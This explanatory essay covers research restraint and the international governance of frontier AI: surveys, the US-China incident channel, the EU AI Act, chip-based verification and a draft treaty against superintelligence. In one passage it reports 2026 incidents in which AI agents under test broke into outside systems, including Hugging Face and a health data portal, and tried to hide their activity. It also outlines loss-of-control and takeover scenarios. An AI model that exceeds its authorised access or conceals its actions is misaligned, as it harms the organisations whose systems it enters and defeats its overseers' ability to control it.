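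So far nobody is known to have defied them. A footnote in the July 2026 policy also extends the American funding ban to creating mirror organisms. But hardly anyone has given anything up, because no laboratory could have made a mirror bacterium in the meantime, no company was selling one, and scientists can study most of the useful mirror-image molecules without making a living cell.

These cases suggest that voluntary restraint usually lasts while researchers give up little. The bird-flu researchers who stopped their work in 2012 had much more to lose, and they resumed after a year. Restraint that requires little sacrifice can still be worth having if it lasts until governments write it into law. It is also easier to extend across borders, since no country falls behind by giving up something that nobody can yet do.

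Mirror biology will become a harder case as the work gets closer to a living cell. Some chemists want to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because it could produce drugs that the body breaks down more slowly. It would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. The American footnote covers the creation of the organism but does not mention the ribosome. A rule that stopped the work at an earlier stage would be safer, but some chemists would have to give up research they already do.

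## The same argument applied to artificial intelligence

Few kinds of research would be harder to give up than frontier AI, the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, because companies earn billions from these systems and armed forces want them. But some writers put this work in the same class as experiments on pandemic viruses, because a failure inside one organisation could harm people everywhere.

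People who apply this argument to AI most fear losing control of a system that a company has trained to pursue goals on its own. The system could learn goals the company did not intend and act on them through computer networks before anyone could stop it. The harm could easily cross borders. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, adds that investigators may be unable to link a harmful system to any particular country, leaving it unclear whose law applies.

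In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, accessed outside systems without permission while companies were testing them. According to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed the same month that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

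These incidents caused no known deaths. They resemble a laboratory escape in which containment fails but the organism isn't dangerous enough to start an epidemic. Researchers disagree widely about how much worse a future accident could be. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, though most of the people they invited did not reply. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society slowly enough for fairly ordinary safety measures to work.

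### What people tell pollsters about AI

The optimists' first premise, that people oppose research that risks mass death, is better supported for AI than for pathogens. Four surveys from around 2025 asked about rules or limits on AI. Gallup ran one with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which both campaign for limits on AI, commissioned two others. The University of Melbourne ran the largest with the accounting firm KPMG.

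| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP, spring 2025 | About 3,000 Americans | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% develop faster |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 Americans | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
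| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether to outlaw AI that is smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Melbourne and KPMG, winter 2024–25 | About 48,000 people in 47 countries | Whether AI needs regulation, and from whom | 70% say it does, 76% expect international laws |

The Gallup question is the most informative, because most people chose the rules even if they meant slower development. When Hill-HarrisX mentioned cures in its question about virus research, two-thirds of respondents wanted the work to continue. But slower development is a vague drawback. People weren't asked in any of these polls to give up a particular medicine or to let China take the lead, and either might have changed the result.

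The surveys also predate the incidents of 2026, which may have increased support for limits. In the midterm elections that November, voters from both parties opposed the unrestricted building of data centres, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That is weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, since communities have also objected to noise and environmental damage.

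### An essay, an accord and a European law

The American record on the second premise, that governments turn public opposition into policy, so far consists mostly of voluntary promises. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

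On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor might detect a problem, but the accord is voluntary, so no court or regulator can penalise a company that ignores the auditor.

Some American politicians want much more. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people might lose control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in every field. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

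The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must then assess the risks and report serious incidents, and can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it fails to. The law also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so it uses access to the market to press them to comply, much as aviation rules do.

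AI companies are a far richer lobby than a dozen virology laboratories, so Olson's explanation of why small groups defeat large ones should apply even more strongly to them. But the companies don't all want the same thing. A company that would prefer to slow down may lose customers if it does so alone, so it has a reason to support a rule that binds its competitors too. Companies that already screen orders for synthetic DNA want a law for the same reason.

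### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The third premise, that states which fear the same disaster can agree on rules, depends mainly on the United States and China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had held a first dialogue on AI by 24 September 2026. At a summit in Washington that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

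The channel would be an AI version of the duty to notify other countries of a nuclear accident or a disease outbreak. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. An AI agent that entered websites in either country without authorization would likely trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. With that higher threshold, neither government would necessarily hear about near misses.

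Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should also help the two countries share good methods for testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). According to Bessent, the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or which operations would count as major military actions.

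At the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but back in Washington on 20 November he said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ found no details of what these would contain or when negotiations would start. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. At the end of November Trump and Xi had a dialogue, a planned channel and an oral understanding about weapons, none of which limits what a company may build.

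Competition explains much of this caution. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows.

The earlier example of two states and a risky line of research shows why higher competitive stakes make agreement harder. Both states preferred a mutual halt once they put the chance of disaster from each programme above 0.2 per cent, and above 0.4 per cent the agreement needed no penalties. If AI makes the gain from proceeding and the loss from falling behind ten times as large, while a disaster costs the same, those thresholds rise to 2 and 4 per cent. A larger disaster would lower them. Two governments could therefore read the same evidence and disagree about whether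 they need a treaty.

### If COVID-19 did not bring a ban

Some people think the history of gain-of-function research already shows that an AI treaty is hopeless. So8res (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, makes the argument most directly. So8res is the screen name of Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. In outline, he argues:

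1. COVID-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so it gave governments an unusually strong warning about pandemics.
2. Gain-of-function research was an easy target, because few people do it, governments pay for much of it and no large industry depends on it.
3. Governments still did not ban it worldwide.
4. AI has far more money and power behind it, so a warning about AI will not produce a ban either.

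The history of successful bans supports step 4. Kaj Sotala, replying to Soares, recalled research by Anders Sandberg suggesting that governments find it easy to ban things that nobody really wants. His examples were human cloning, chemical weapons, which are not very effective in modern war, and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which had good substitutes. Frontier AI is different because companies, consumers and armed forces all want it.

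Other readers objected that one failure can't support such a general conclusion. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed out that a government may handle a hard problem well and an easier one badly, and suggested there might still be a 10 per cent chance of sensible action on AI. Another reader noted that very few states built nuclear weapons, although many had strong reasons to want them. Limiting their spread was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* added that COVID-19 should cause despair only in someone who had expected governments to be rational and quick.

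The nuclear comparison is also weak, because with AI the two strongest powers would have to restrain themselves. In the nuclear case, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and many of those countries depended on one of them for protection.

Soares wrote before the American government tightened its rules on pathogen research with the order of May 2025 and the funding ban of July 2026, so step 3 no longer describes what the United States is willing to do, though it still holds for the world as a whole. Wain-Hobson notes in *Caring, the problem within* that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia did not follow the American order, and that the change took 13 years and came from an unexpected direction. This suggests that national rules on AI may also come late and suddenly, and that other countries may be slow to copy them.

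Step 1 also assumes that COVID-19 was a warning about laboratories. Its origin is still undetermined, so governments have never had to respond to a pandemic that everyone agreed began with a research accident.

### Whether an AI disaster would bring regulation

A disaster that people clearly blamed on an AI company might have a stronger effect than COVID-19 did. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (lc, 2022) compares such a disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which caused no immediate deaths but was plainly man-made, and after which American nuclear regulation became much stricter. The writer expects that after an AI disaster the company responsible would at least close its AI research, and that Congress would create an agency like the Food and Drug Administration.

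This prediction holds only if the public knows what happened. Donald Hobson, in reply, imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. In his scenario, some experts blame an AI that took over the control systems, while others blame human hackers, terrorists or an accident. By the time most experts agree that it was an AI, a year has passed, the explosion is no longer in the news and nobody knows which AI was responsible. The Hugging Face attack was an easier case because OpenAI could examine its own agents' records and chose to disclose what it found.

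Other replies questioned what new rules would achieve. Nuclear regulation restricted power stations while governments kept their weapons, and AI rules could likewise restrict companies while armies kept developing the technology. New projects might also replace those that a government closed, perhaps abroad or in secret. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, thought a disaster could slow or speed up the development of dangerous AI, and that the prediction was too confident.

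The forecaster Eli Lifland, replying to Soares, estimated the probability of each step in the sequence. He gave a 75 per cent chance that at least one warning would occur, 50 per cent that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, 35 per cent that they would have enough influence to carry it out, and 5 per cent that the plan would then make the difference between catastrophe and a good outcome. The first three estimates multiply to about 13 per cent, and the fourth reduces the total to about 0.7 per cent. Lifland described the estimates as very rough.

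The safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, by contrast, expected warnings to work mainly on AI companies, which could change their own behaviour without a law. The first months after the 2026 incidents fit that view fairly well, since the companies promised to admit outside evaluators while the American government relied on a voluntary accord. Those months also fit another reader's worry that a small accident would not produce strong rules. But KJZZ links Trump's sudden interest in guardrails to political pressure over growing technology outages in the United States, and the response could still become stricter if such problems continue.

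### Counting chips

The fourth premise, that states can enforce what they agree to, is in one respect more plausible for AI than for viruses. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A regime could record each chip when it leaves the factory, check where it is, and inspect what the large data centres are doing.

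Inspectors could account for chips much as they do for uranium, since neither multiplies. A finished AI model is more like a virus, because anyone with the file can copy it. Chip monitoring is therefore much better at preventing someone from training a dangerous model than at recovering one that has leaked.

The supply of chips may also become less concentrated. TechRadar reports that China has placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under an approved licence. Bessent attributes this to Chinese efforts to build their own chips, though he thinks they are many years behind. Chinese organisations have rented computing capacity in foreign data centres, a practice the American government has moved to restrict. A register that recorded only who owned each chip would miss these renters. American export controls could make a shared register harder to negotiate, because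 China might suspect that the United States would use the register to hold back Chinese industry.

Better algorithms are a more basic problem, because they reduce the computing that a violator needs. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount required to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes *C* operations to train now would take

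*C* × 2^(−*t*/8)

after *t* months. A model that needs 10^25 operations today would need only 10^24 after about 27 months. Epoch's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which gives anything from 17 to 47 months. A fixed limit on computing would therefore allow steadily more capable models unless governments kept lowering it or also slowed the research that makes training more efficient.

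*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that verification could become much harder because of both this and distributed training, in which a developer spreads the work over many sites. The paper assumes that the violator is a determined and well-funded state, but it still argues that several incomplete methods could together form an effective system, much as Stiefel and colleagues suggest for biology.

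### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025, MIRI published one of the most detailed proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out draft articles with a commentary. The agreement relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, and would stay in force until developers could proceed safely. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

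The draft bans training any new model with more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need official monitoring. People could keep using existing AI products that the coalition considered safe. Anyone with advanced chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in declared buildings where inspectors could check their use.

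The 16-chip limit is meant to keep hidden clusters too small to be much use to a violator. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 per cent of that during training. At that rate, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. But 100 such clusters could do it in about 18 days if their owner could link them without losing speed. At present the links would slow them down considerably, but progress in distributed training could reduce that loss, which worries the people who design these limits.

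The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. This provision most resembles a ban on dangerous virology and is similarly hard to enforce, because two scientists with ordinary computers can work on a better algorithm outside a data centre. The follow-up paper *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines ways to check compliance but leaves open exactly which research a treaty should forbid. It also acknowledges that the choice of inspectors affects both security and political support. Governments want strong evidence of their rivals' compliance, but each would have to let outsiders learn about its own secret research.

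Unlike the White House accord, the MIRI draft has serious penalties. Members could demand inspections at short notice. They would normally respond to a violation with trade restrictions, sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or there was no time for them, a member could sabotage or attack the facilities of any country trying to build superintelligence, including one that had never joined.

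MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet and that its numerical limits are guesses. It would leave many details to later negotiation, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left each country to negotiate inspection arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chesterman's earlier proposal for an international AI agency also follows the nuclear model by offering countries access to the benefits of AI in return for accepting limits. That might attract poorer countries that would otherwise see a treaty as a way for two powers to keep the technology for themselves.

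Narayanan and Kapoor reject the general approach. They argue that attempts to stop AI from spreading are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few organisations, and that societies should instead focus on withstanding accidents and attacks. A ban on new frontier models would also delay medical and scientific advances, which matters much more to people who don't expect extinction than to those who do.

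The same disagreement is more dangerous when it concerns penalties. A government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone might regard bombing a foreign data centre as self-defence. If the country that owned the data centre thought the danger was imaginary, it would regard the bombing as an act of war. Both states that would have to lead the coalition have nuclear weapons.
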